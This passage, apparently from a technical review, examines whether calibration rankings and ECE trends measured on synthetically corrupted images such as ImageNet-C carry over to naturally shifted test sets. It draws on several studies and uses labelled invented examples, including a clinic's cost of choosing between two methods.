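*CNS-Bench* (2025) applied the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C at seven strengths and found that the accuracy ranking of models changed with the strength, which a single average hides. The same could happen with calibration, so anyone claiming that a calibration ranking carries over should specify the strength or the average it is based on.

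The ranking of methods by expected calibration error (ECE) can carry over from corrupted to natural images even if the ECE values do not. Three methods might have ECEs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on corrupted images and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 on natural ones. A researcher could still use the corrupted images to choose the best-calibrated method, but not to estimate its ECE on natural images.

Testing the claim about added information requires comparing the corruption test with the clean test set that anyone who trains a model already has. If ECE on corrupted images has a rank agreement of 0.5 with ECE on naturally shifted images, the corruption test looks useful. But if clean ECE has a rank agreement of 0.6, it is the better single guide. The two scores might still work better together, so a stricter version of the claim is that the corruption score helps to distinguish models with the same clean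 ECE.

### A reversal with two methods

The following numbers are invented. Methods A and B are equally accurate on each test, and each assigns the same confidence to every image in a test set, so the ECE is the absolute difference between that confidence and the accuracy.

| Test images | Accuracy of both | A's confidence | A's ECE | B's confidence | B's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
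| Naturally shifted | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

A is better calibrated on the corrupted images and B on the natural ones, so the ranking reverses. This happens because A is less confident than B on both tests. Low confidence is appropriate for the corrupted images, where half of the predictions are wrong, but it makes A underconfident on the natural images. B is overconfident on both, though only slightly on the natural images. A's ECE changes by 0.03 between the tests and B's by 0.15, so a method whose ECE level carries over fairly well can still be the wrong choice for natural images.

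Suppose a clinic chose A because of the corruption test. A wrong diagnosis costs it €100 on average, and an expert review costs €30 per picture. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains Chow's rule, which is to accept a prediction only if the probability that it is right exceeds 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Here the threshold is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70. A's confidence on the natural images is 0.66, so the clinic sends every picture to the expert, which costs €30,000 per 1,000 pictures. B's confidence is 0.77, so with B the clinic would accept every prediction, and about 260 per 1,000 would be wrong, at a cost of €26,000. Choosing A costs the clinic €4,000 more per 1,000 pictures than choosing B.

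A general formula gives the same answer. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that miscalibration costs nothing unless it puts the confidence on the wrong side of the threshold. If it does, the loss is proportional to the distance between the true rate and the threshold. For this clinic the loss per picture is

$$100 \times |0.74 - 0.70| = 4 \text{ euros}.$$

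The loss depends on the price of a review, as the next table shows for 1,000 natural images.

| Cost of one review | Threshold | Total cost with A | Total cost with B | Extra cost of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 0.80 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| €24 | 0.76 | €24,000 | €26,000 | −€2,000 |
| €30 | 0.70 | €30,000 | €26,000 | €4,000 |
| €33 | 0.67 | €33,000 | €26,000 | €7,000 |
| €40 | 0.60 | €26,000 | €26,000 | €0 |

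At a review cost of €24, A is the better choice despite its higher ECE, because B's slight overconfidence leads the clinic to accept predictions it should have sent for review. In this example, the ECE limits the loss from miscalibration to at most €8 per picture with A and €3 with B. A method with a lower ECE is therefore safer for someone who doesn't yet know the threshold, but it isn't better at every threshold. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that calibrated probabilities are useful because people who weigh errors differently can all base their decisions on them.

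The corruption test's result holds for images like the ones it used. At a threshold of 0.60, a clinic whose pictures resembled the corrupted ones would accept all of B's predictions and pay €50,000 per 1,000 pictures, compared with €40,000 for A.

The clinic could also keep A and lower its threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this removes as much of the loss from miscalibration as recalibration does, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. But the clinic would need its own labelled pictures to find the right threshold, and it could use those to compare A and B directly.

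### Rank agreement can hide a change of winner

With more than two methods, researchers usually summarise rank agreement in one number. Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of methods and counts whether both tests put the pair in the same order. For $n$ methods without ties it is

$$\frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

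Someone who only wants to deploy the best method cannot tell from Kendall's rank correlation coefficient whether a corruption suite would have picked it. Suppose the suite ranks four methods ABCD, from best to worst, and a natural test set ranks them BACD. Only one of the six pairs has switched places, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Many readers would take that as good agreement, but the best method has changed. The coefficient is also 0.67 if the natural test set ranks them ABDC, where A is still best. A is also best in the order ADCB, although three pairs have switched and the coefficient is 0.

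Longer lists have the same problem. If ten methods keep their order except that the top two switch, the coefficient is 0.96. In short lists, agreement can also easily arise by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders of four methods have a coefficient of at least 0.67 with ABCD, so a random order would reach that value one time in six.

Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret as the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. That share is half the difference between 1 and the coefficient, so 0.67 means that about 17% of pairs disagree. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, interprets a coefficient of 0.86 as disagreement on 7% of pairs. Spearman's coefficient, which correlates the positions in the two lists, is 0.80 for ABCD and BACD, while Kendall's is 0.67. A study that reports Spearman's coefficient can therefore appear to show better agreement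 than one that reports Kendall's, even if the rankings are the same.

Some versions of Kendall's coefficient give more weight to switches near the top of a list, and *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) reviews several of them. They are better suited to choosing among the leading methods, but they still ignore how far apart the methods are. If A and B differ by 0.001 in ECE, it hardly matters which comes first. A more direct measure is the natural-image ECE of the method chosen using the corruption suite, minus the lowest natural-image ECE of any method. In the clinic example, this is 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05.

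### The precedent from accuracy

In 2020, Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness on synthetic shifts predicts robustness on natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. The models included 86 designed to be robust, for example by training on distorted images, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set.

Accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy on clean images. They fitted a curve to the models without any special robustness training, which predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from clean accuracy. If $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's clean accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted set and $\beta$ the fitted curve, its effective robustness is

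$$\rho = \text{acc}_2 - \beta(\text{acc}_1).$$

If ordinary models with a clean accuracy of 0.76 usually reach 0.63 on a shifted set, a model with the same clean accuracy that reaches 0.66 has an effective robustness of 0.03. A training method can raise effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because it may lower accuracy on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted set. For example, training on images altered to fool the model gave positive effective robustness on video frames but usually little or no relative robustness.

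"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports "often little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. Across models, the linear correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) was 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet. It was higher on two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. For example, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered contrast have almost the same clean accuracy, 71.6% and 72.0%. The ResNet-50 is far more accurate on corrupted images, at 40.9% against 31.3%, but both do slightly worse on ImageNetV2 than their clean accuracy predicts.

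Some single corruptions correlated better with particular natural sets, but training on them did not bring the expected benefit. One model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy under that corruption, while an ordinary model lost 12. On video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

Other researchers have found more transfer. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on images distorted in many ways. The model became much more accurate on ImageNet-C, and its error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, with almost no change on clean images of the same classes. They also collected 1,000 photographs with real blur, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. But none of their distortion methods helped much when a model trained on North American shopfronts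 was tested on French ones, and the best lowered the error only from 56.7% to 55.4%.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared street scenes in real bad weather with synthetic corruptions and found that average performance on the two was strongly correlated. In both studies, results carried over best when the natural shift resembled the synthetic corruption. That fits the low correlations for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, whose photographs differ from ImageNet's in other ways.

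Whether a result carries over also depends on which of the six claims is being tested. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from several replications that accuracy rankings on ImageNet largely carry over to other image datasets, although the accuracies themselves do not. This is compatible with Taori and colleagues' result, because clean accuracy keeps the overall order stable and the corruption score adds little information beyond clean accuracy. The order of accuracies can therefore carry over even when the claim about added information fails.

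### Why accuracy does not settle the matter for calibration

Taori and colleagues measured only accuracy. Their comparison would not distinguish methods A and B, which have equal accuracy on both tests, or any two versions of a network that differ only in temperature, since temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Many methods that researchers compare for calibration differ mainly in confidence, so researchers cannot use the accuracy results to rank them.

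Clean scores may also be less informative about calibration under natural shift than about accuracy. Clean accuracy already predicted natural accuracy so well that corruption accuracy added little. Clean ECE is easy to bring close to zero with temperature scaling, after which it hardly distinguishes one model from another. This leaves a corruption test more room to add information. In the experiments in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), it did so for calibration but for almost no other measure.

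Still, the accuracy results give some reason for caution, because the confidence gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy. Suppose training on noisy images raises B's accuracy on corrupted images from 0.50 to 0.60 and leaves its confidence at 0.68. Its ECE on those images falls from 0.18 to 0.08. If its accuracy and confidence on natural images stay the same, so does its ECE there. The improvement in calibration then fails to carry over because accuracy improved only on the corrupted images.

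How closely calibration follows accuracy depends on the models. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE rises with the error rate across datasets in every family of networks they examined. For some families, a power law fits well, $\text{ECE} = a x^k$, where $x$ is the error rate and $a$ and $k$ are constants for the family. But the families differ consistently, so two models with the same error rate can have quite different ECEs. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found a strong rank correlation between accuracy and ECE among its 1,000 most accurate models, but the correlation disappeared when the comparison included the top 4,000. An accuracy ranking is therefore a poor substitute for measuring calibration in a varied set of models.

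## Whether calibration worsens with shift in the same way on both tests

In a large 2019 experiment on synthetically corrupted images, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration worsens as the corruption gets stronger, whichever method is used to estimate uncertainty. For several years, this was the usual answer to how calibration changes under shift. In later experiments on newer networks, however, ECE sometimes fell as images got harder, on both corrupted and natural images.

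### The 2019 experiment

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set (16 corruption types at five severities). They compared the ordinary network with temperature scaling, with an ensemble of ten networks and with several approximate Bayesian methods, which average predictions over many plausible versions of one network. Dropout does this by switching off random parts of the network, here 128 times per image. Variational inference learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single value. Two variants that need less computation apply these ideas only to the last layer. The training photographs were only flipped and cropped, so none of the methods had been trained on the corruptions.

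As severity increased, accuracy fell and ECE rose for every method on both datasets. The appendix gives the quartiles of ECE across all corrupted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
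| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

These quartiles pool the five severities, so they show how widely ECE varied and not the rise itself, which Ovadia and colleagues plot separately for each severity. The spread is large. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the ordinary network's ECE was about 0.29 or higher, and temperature scaling still left it at 0.18 or higher. A shortage of capacity does not seem to be the cause, because CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. (Ensembles did best overall,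 but whether that ranking holds on natural images is a separate question.)

More recent corruption tests show the same trend. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that ECE rises steadily with severity on CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, for every recalibration method it compares. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite experiments, models pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a mean ECE of 0.023 on clean images from two datasets and 0.44 under simulated cloud at the third severity level. For general-purpose image models, it rose from 0.024 to 0.25.

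None of this evidence concerns natural shift. Ovadia and colleagues also rotated handwritten digits and scrambled the categories in advertising data, but those changes are artificial too. In their one real-world problem, from genomics, they tested whether a model could recognise that a DNA sequence came from an unfamiliar class of bacteria. ECE does not apply to such sequences because the model has no correct class to choose.

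### Newer networks behave differently on both tests

In June 2025, Hekler and colleagues reported a comparison of both kinds of shift. They took six networks already trained for ImageNet and tested them on the ordinary validation photographs, 95 corrupted sets from ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, and ImageNet-A. They fitted the recalibration methods on a random tenth of the validation photographs and removed the corrupted copies of those photographs from ImageNet-C, so that the same pictures weren't used for both fitting and testing.

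Hekler and colleagues describe ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the Swin Transformer as traditional networks. They call the other three, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, current-generation, as these date from 2022 and 2023. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. The other four are transformers, which split the image into patches and combine information from all of them.

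On clean photographs, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. This contradicts Minderer and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy and calibration had improved together. All three newer networks were also underconfident, which is unusual. Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern with other bin counts and calibration measures.

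On ImageNet-C, averaged over 19 corruption types, the ECE of the traditional networks rose with severity, as Ovadia and colleagues would have predicted. The ECE of the newer networks fell, even though their accuracy also fell. The two groups of networks differed in the same way on the natural test sets.

| Test set | Traditional networks | Newer networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, rising severity | ECE rises | ECE falls |
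| ImageNetV2, compared with clean images | ECE rises by 0.016 to 0.051 | ECE falls by 0.022 to 0.037 |
| ImageNet-A, compared with clean images | ECE rises sharply | ECE stays about the same, slightly lower for ConvNeXt |

ImageNetV2 is the more convincing of the two natural sets. A steep rise in ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-A is partly due to how the images were chosen, because the test's makers selected ones that ResNet-50 had misclassified. ImageNetV2 doesn't have this bias, but its shift is mild, so the comparison doesn't show how well calibrated the newer networks would be on images from a new camera or hospital.

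### Why ECE can fall as images get harder

The confidence gap explains the split. Suppose a network's gap on clean images is $g_0$, and a shift lowers its accuracy by $a$ and its mean confidence by $c$. The new gap is

$$g = g_0 + (a - c).$$

Confidence usually falls by less than accuracy, so $a - c$ is positive and the gap rises. Hekler and colleagues found this rise in all six networks, on both corrupted and natural images, though it was much smaller in the newer networks. In this invented example, two networks have the same fall in accuracy and the same fall in confidence, but one starts with a positive gap and the other with a negative gap.

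| | Clean | Mild shift | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Loss of confidence | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gap of the network that starts overconfident | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Gap of the network that starts underconfident | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

If overconfidence and underconfidence on different predictions cancel little, ECE is about the size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The overconfident network's ECE then rises throughout, while the other network's falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and then rises to 0.08. The second network's confidence responds to the shift no better than the first's, so its ECE falls at first only because it started out underconfident.

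A real network shows this fall and rise on natural images. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested 13 pretrained networks on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. Most had first trained on ImageNet-21k, the much larger collection from which the 1,000-class ImageNet comes. The paper also tested versions of three architectures trained only on the 1,000 classes. The table gives the ECE of two of these architectures, with and without ImageNet-21k training.

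| Network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, with ImageNet-21k | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.021 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Swin-B, without | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.087 | 0.204 | 0.228 |
| ConvNeXt-B, with ImageNet-21k | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| ConvNeXt-B, without | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.226 | 0.228 |

The pretrained Swin-B's accuracy was 85% on clean images, 75% on ImageNetV2, 60% on ImageNet-R, 50% on ImageNet-A and 45% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its ECE fell over the first two drops in accuracy and was much higher on the two hardest sets. Pinto and colleagues do not report whether the network was over- or underconfident, but one would expect this pattern in ECE if it started underconfident and became overconfident.

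The table also shows that an architecture's year is a poor guide to its behaviour. One of the three traditional networks that Hekler and colleagues tested was a Swin trained on the 1,000 classes alone, and its ECE rose under shift. The pretrained Swin-B behaves more like their newer group. Extra pretraining can't be the whole explanation, since their ViT also had it and its ECE still rose. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but they did not run experiments to separate these causes.

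Even two versions of the same architecture can differ in calibration on clean images. The pretrained ConvNeXt-B that Pinto and colleagues used had a clean ECE of 0.029, while the one in the later experiment had 0.094. Only the later network's ECE fell on ImageNetV2. Predicting the trend therefore requires measuring the particular network's confidence gap on clean images.

### How quickly confidence falls behind accuracy

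Calibration may worsen on both kinds of test but at different rates. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* compares how much it worsens on each when accuracy falls by the same amount. Its natural shift uses photographs of subtypes missing from the training data, and it sets each corruption to the strength that lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy as much as those subtypes do. It leaves out any corruption whose five severities do not span that loss, so the number of corruption types used ranges from 14 on one dataset to three on another.

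When accuracy fell by the same amount, the corruptions lowered mean confidence by 17.3 percentage points and the new subtypes by 9.9. Confidence fell more under the corruptions on every dataset. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew by 7.4 points more under the natural shift. If this holds for other natural shifts, a corruption test will underestimate how overconfident a model becomes for a given loss of accuracy. However, the experiment covers only one architecture and one kind of natural shift, and the comparison on one dataset uses only three corruptions.

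### Recalibration can make things worse

A temperature fitted on clean images moves the gap on those images to about zero. For an underconfident network this removes the cushion that made its ECE fall. Suppose the network starts with a gap of $-u$ and a shift raises the gap by $d$. If recalibration adds about $u$ to the gap at every level of shift, the size of the gap is $|d - u|$ without recalibration and $d$ with it. Recalibration then does harm whenever

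$$d > |d - u|, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad d > \frac{u}{2}.$$

For the underconfident network in the invented example, $u$ is 0.09, so the turning point is a rise of 0.045. Under the mild shift, the gap rises by 0.04 and recalibration still helps slightly. Under the moderate shift, it rises by 0.10, which leaves the network overconfident by 0.10 with recalibration and by 0.01 without it.

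Hekler and colleagues found this effect in EVA. On ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The three more flexible methods they tried also worsened calibration at those severities. But on clean images and at severities 1 and 2, recalibration greatly improved the newer networks' calibration, and it cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016.

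The effect also appeared on natural images. For ConvNeXt, recalibration helped a lot on ImageNetV2 but raised ECE on ImageNet-A. For EVA, it raised ECE even on ImageNetV2, which is a mild shift. ResNet and ViT improved on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A, and recalibration hardly changed Swin's calibration anywhere. Both kinds of test therefore showed that recalibration can do harm, but the corruption severities can't be used to determine how much natural shift makes it harmful. A gap that rises faster under natural shift would produce EVA's result, but nobody has measured EVA's gap at matched accuracy loss.

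Even when recalibration backfired, the newer networks still had lower ECE under severe shift than the traditional networks. But someone who deploys an underconfident network and expects a large shift may do better not to recalibrate it.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) examines a partly similar case, a shift between hospitals. It fits temperatures for two networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and applies them unchanged to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital. The temperatures are below 1, so they raise the networks' confidence.

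| Network and condition | ECE at the new hospital, no scaling | ECE with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| DenseNet, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| ResNet, pleural effusion | 0.181 | 0.181 |

The changes in ECE are too small and mixed to show that temperature scaling made calibration worse, but it didn't consistently improve calibration either. The paper gives more weight to the rise in confidence in wrong predictions, which any temperature below 1 would cause on clean or shifted images. This rise still matters for safety because a system that abstains when its confidence is low would be less likely to refer these errors to a doctor.

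### The same architectures on medical images

Hekler and colleagues also asked whether their ImageNet results hold in medicine. They took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks that had trained on ImageNet and trained them further on four public datasets:

- 780 breast ultrasound images
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes
- 109,309 scans of the retina in four classes
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia

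On all four, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Temperature scaling and a closely related method were the most reliable ways to recalibrate, whereas more flexible methods did best on clean ImageNet photographs.

The shift experiments applied 15 software corruptions at five severities to the skin photographs only. Some imitated faults specific to this kind of photography, such as black corners or stray characters. ECE now rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose least, while ConvNeXt's stayed lowest.

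This part of the work changes the subject of the pictures, but the shift is still synthetic, so it can't show whether a corruption test on skin photographs predicts calibration at a new clinic. It does show that the falling ECE of the newer networks is not a fixed property of their design. Hekler and colleagues attribute the fall to training on vast numbers of similar pictures, which medical datasets cannot provide. The gap formula suggests more specifically that further training on a small dataset may remove the initial underconfidence. In either case, a team that fine-tunes ConvNeXt for medical use should not expect the trend seen on ImageNet.

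### Levels of ECE do not match

A fair comparison of calibration error levels requires the same networks on every test set. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) make such a comparison for four Vision Transformers in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used ImageNet-C only at severity 5, and report both the mean ECE over corruption types and the ECE for the worst type. In the network names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

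| Network | Clean | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, worst type | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.186 | 0.142 | 0.154 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.113 | 0.192 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.094 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.132 | 0.151 |

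Every shift, synthetic or natural, raised the ECE of all four networks. But using the mean ECE on ImageNet-C as a forecast would have overestimated ECE on ImageNetV2 by 0.02 to 0.04 and underestimated it on ImageNet-Sketch by 0.04 to 0.06. ECE on the worst corruption type is not a safe upper limit either, since ViT-B/32 had a higher ECE on ImageNet-A, and ViT-L/16 had a higher ECE on ImageNet-Sketch. Milder corruptions would probably have matched ImageNetV2 better, but a user can't know which severity to choose without labelled images from the new setting.

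A ResNet-50 was also less well calibrated on sketches than on severely corrupted images. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) lists the network's ECE before recalibration as 0.138 on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and 0.223 on ImageNet-Sketch. The second figure is 1.6 times the first, and the ratio for the four transformers is between 1.4 and 1.6. The ratio is fairly steady across these five networks, but ECE rises under shift in all of them, and there is no reason to expect a similar ratio in a network that starts out underconfident.

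On the natural sets also, a larger loss of accuracy does not always come with a higher ECE. All four transformers have a lower ECE on ImageNet-R than on ImageNetV2, although ImageNet-R is harder. In the tests by Pinto and colleagues, ViT-L/16 had 74% accuracy and an ECE of 0.055 on ImageNetV2, and 62% accuracy and an ECE of 0.029 on ImageNet-R. Part of the difference may arise because ImageNet-R has fewer classes. Minderer and colleagues discard the scores for the 800 classes it lacks before computing confidence and accuracy, so ECEs on ImageNet-R are comparable only between studies that treat those scores the same way.

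Differences in procedure affect other levels too. The clean ECE of a ViT-B/16 is 0.014 in the main results of Pinto and colleagues, 0.036 in those of Mukhoti and colleagues and 0.038 in those of Hekler and colleagues. The three groups used versions with different accuracies. Pinto and colleagues also switched to the resizing and cropping settings that the software library recommends for BiT-R50x1, a ResNet variant. Its ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.018 on ImageNetV2 and from 0.43 to 0.20 on ImageNet-A. This is more than the difference between most of the test sets in the table above.

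ECE can also differ between diagnoses under a single natural shift. In the chest X-ray experiment, the ResNet had an ECE of 0.022 for one condition and 0.181 for another after the same change of hospital. A hospital therefore has to measure ECE separately for each diagnosis.

The direction of change carries over best between the two tests. Confidence falls less than accuracy on both kinds of image, so the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) moves towards overconfidence. Whether the network becomes overconfident depends on its starting gap and the size of the shift. The trend in ECE also carries over, but it depends on the starting gap too. ECE rises for networks that start overconfident and at first falls for those that start clearly underconfident. A corruption test is a reasonable guide to both trends if the tester reports the signed gap alongside ECE, but its ECE values should not be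 used to predict ECE on natural images.

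## Whether the ranking of models carries over

Someone who needs a well-calibrated classifier can compare several pretrained networks on clean or corrupted images and pick the one with the lowest ECE. This works only if the networks keep roughly the same order on naturally shifted images. Two large studies suggest different answers. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that the best models on ImageNet were also the best on natural test sets with ImageNet's classes. A year later, Wenzel and colleagues compared networks on a much more varied set of tasks and found that clean ECE predicted ECE under natural shift poorly, while ECE on corrupted images predicted it better.

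### The best ImageNet models stay the best

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. The oldest was AlexNet, and the newest included ViT and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention layers. All the models except CLIP were trained on ImageNet in at least the last stage. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and it classifies an image by picking the class name that fits best. The tests covered clean ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, each with and without temperature scaling.

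A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model has both higher accuracy and lower expected calibration error (ECE). The models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet remained so on all three natural test sets. Results on ImageNet-C were similar, since ECE rose more slowly with corruption severity for MLP-Mixer and ViT than for the other model families.

This is weaker than saying that the whole ranking carries over, because the best models can stay the same while the others change places. It helps someone shortlist strong models but gives little information about the order of the rest.

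Within families, the order by ECE did change. On clean images, larger models were more accurate than smaller ones but slightly worse calibrated. On ImageNet-C at high severities, the larger models of most families were better calibrated. On the natural sets, the more accurate models in a family also tended to be better calibrated, which again favours the larger ones. For many pairs of related models, the order on the natural sets would therefore have matched the order on corrupted images rather than the order on clean ones.

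Any ranking by ECE also depends on how ECE is computed. For BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on large datasets, Minderer and colleagues found that ECE after temperature scaling varied almost linearly with error rate, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. With more bins, each bin holds fewer predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add more to ECE, though less so for more accurate models. The set of models that were Pareto-optimal in accuracy and ECE rarely changed with the choice of bins, which is a good reason to look at the two measures together.

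Ranking models by ECE may matter less than ranking them by accuracy when the differences in ECE are small. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models in a system that can abstain for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every abstention penalty they tried, as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of the images. They found the same result for the other model families.

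### Rank agreement over 172 dataset pairs

Wenzel and colleagues took nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on 36 smaller datasets, producing over 31,000 networks. The networks differed in architecture, learning rate, length of training, data augmentation, number of training pictures, and whether the further training updated all the weights or only the last layer. The datasets belong to ten tasks, and those within a task share their classes. The researchers tested each network on clean pictures from its own dataset, on the same pictures with 17 types of corruption at five severities, and on the other datasets of its task.

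| Task | What differs between datasets | Dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 12 |
| DomainNet | six media, from photographs to quick drawings | 30 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs | 12 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 12 |
| SVIRO | computer-generated interiors of ten car models | 90 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 12 |
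| Camelyon17, FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1 (from WILDS) | hospital, year, camera or laboratory batch | 1 each |

Only 30 of the 172 pairs have real photographs, scans or microscope images on both sides, although Wenzel and colleagues call all of these shifts natural. More than half of the pairs are between computer-generated car interiors from SVIRO. Wenzel and colleagues computed Spearman's coefficient for each pair, then averaged the coefficients so that every task counted equally, which reduces this imbalance. SVIRO has a tenth of the weight, and the 30 pairs of real images have about 62%.

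They kept the pairs separate because pooling them would create false agreement. If one pair of datasets is hard and another easy, networks trained for the hard pair will have high error rates on both of its datasets. A pooled coefficient would then be high even if the order of the networks within each pair were random.

For classification error, the average coefficient was 0.49 between clean and shifted data and 0.44 between corrupted and shifted data, so corrupted images were a slightly worse guide than clean ones. Clean and corrupted error rates were more closely related, at 0.68. When Wenzel and colleagues adjusted for clean error, much as Taori and colleagues had done, the coefficient for corrupted error fell to 0.01, so here too the corruptions added almost no information beyond clean error.

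Of the measures Wenzel and colleagues compared, clean ECE was the worst predictor of its own value under shift. ECE on corrupted images was a clearly better predictor, and no other measure gained as much from the corruptions. The best predictor was a network's average ECE on the task's other shifted datasets. That comparison leaves out the four WILDS tasks, which have only one shifted test set each, so it doesn't cover a change of hospital.

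These results suggest that corrupted ECE is a better single guide to calibration than clean ECE, and in that sense a corruption test adds information. They don't show whether corrupted ECE can be used to distinguish between networks with the same clean ECE, because Wenzel and colleagues made the adjustment described above only for classification error. If a team can get some labelled pictures from other hospitals or cameras, it makes sense to test on those first.

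Averages over ten tasks can also hide large differences between the tasks. Networks with better clean calibration tended to be more accurate at new locations on Terra Incognita, but less accurate on FMoW, the satellite task. A coefficient from one task is therefore weak evidence about the coefficient on another.

### What the factor analysis adds

Wenzel and colleagues also used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many related scores, such as two or three underlying abilities behind results on a dozen school tests. They applied it to up to 7,776 fine-tuned networks, each with 16 scores. Six were measured on clean data: classification error, log-likelihood, ECE, error on pictures altered to fool the network at each of two strengths, and demographic disparity, which compares a network's predictions across groups of pictures. Four of these six were also measured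 on corrupted pictures, and all six were also averaged over the shifted datasets.

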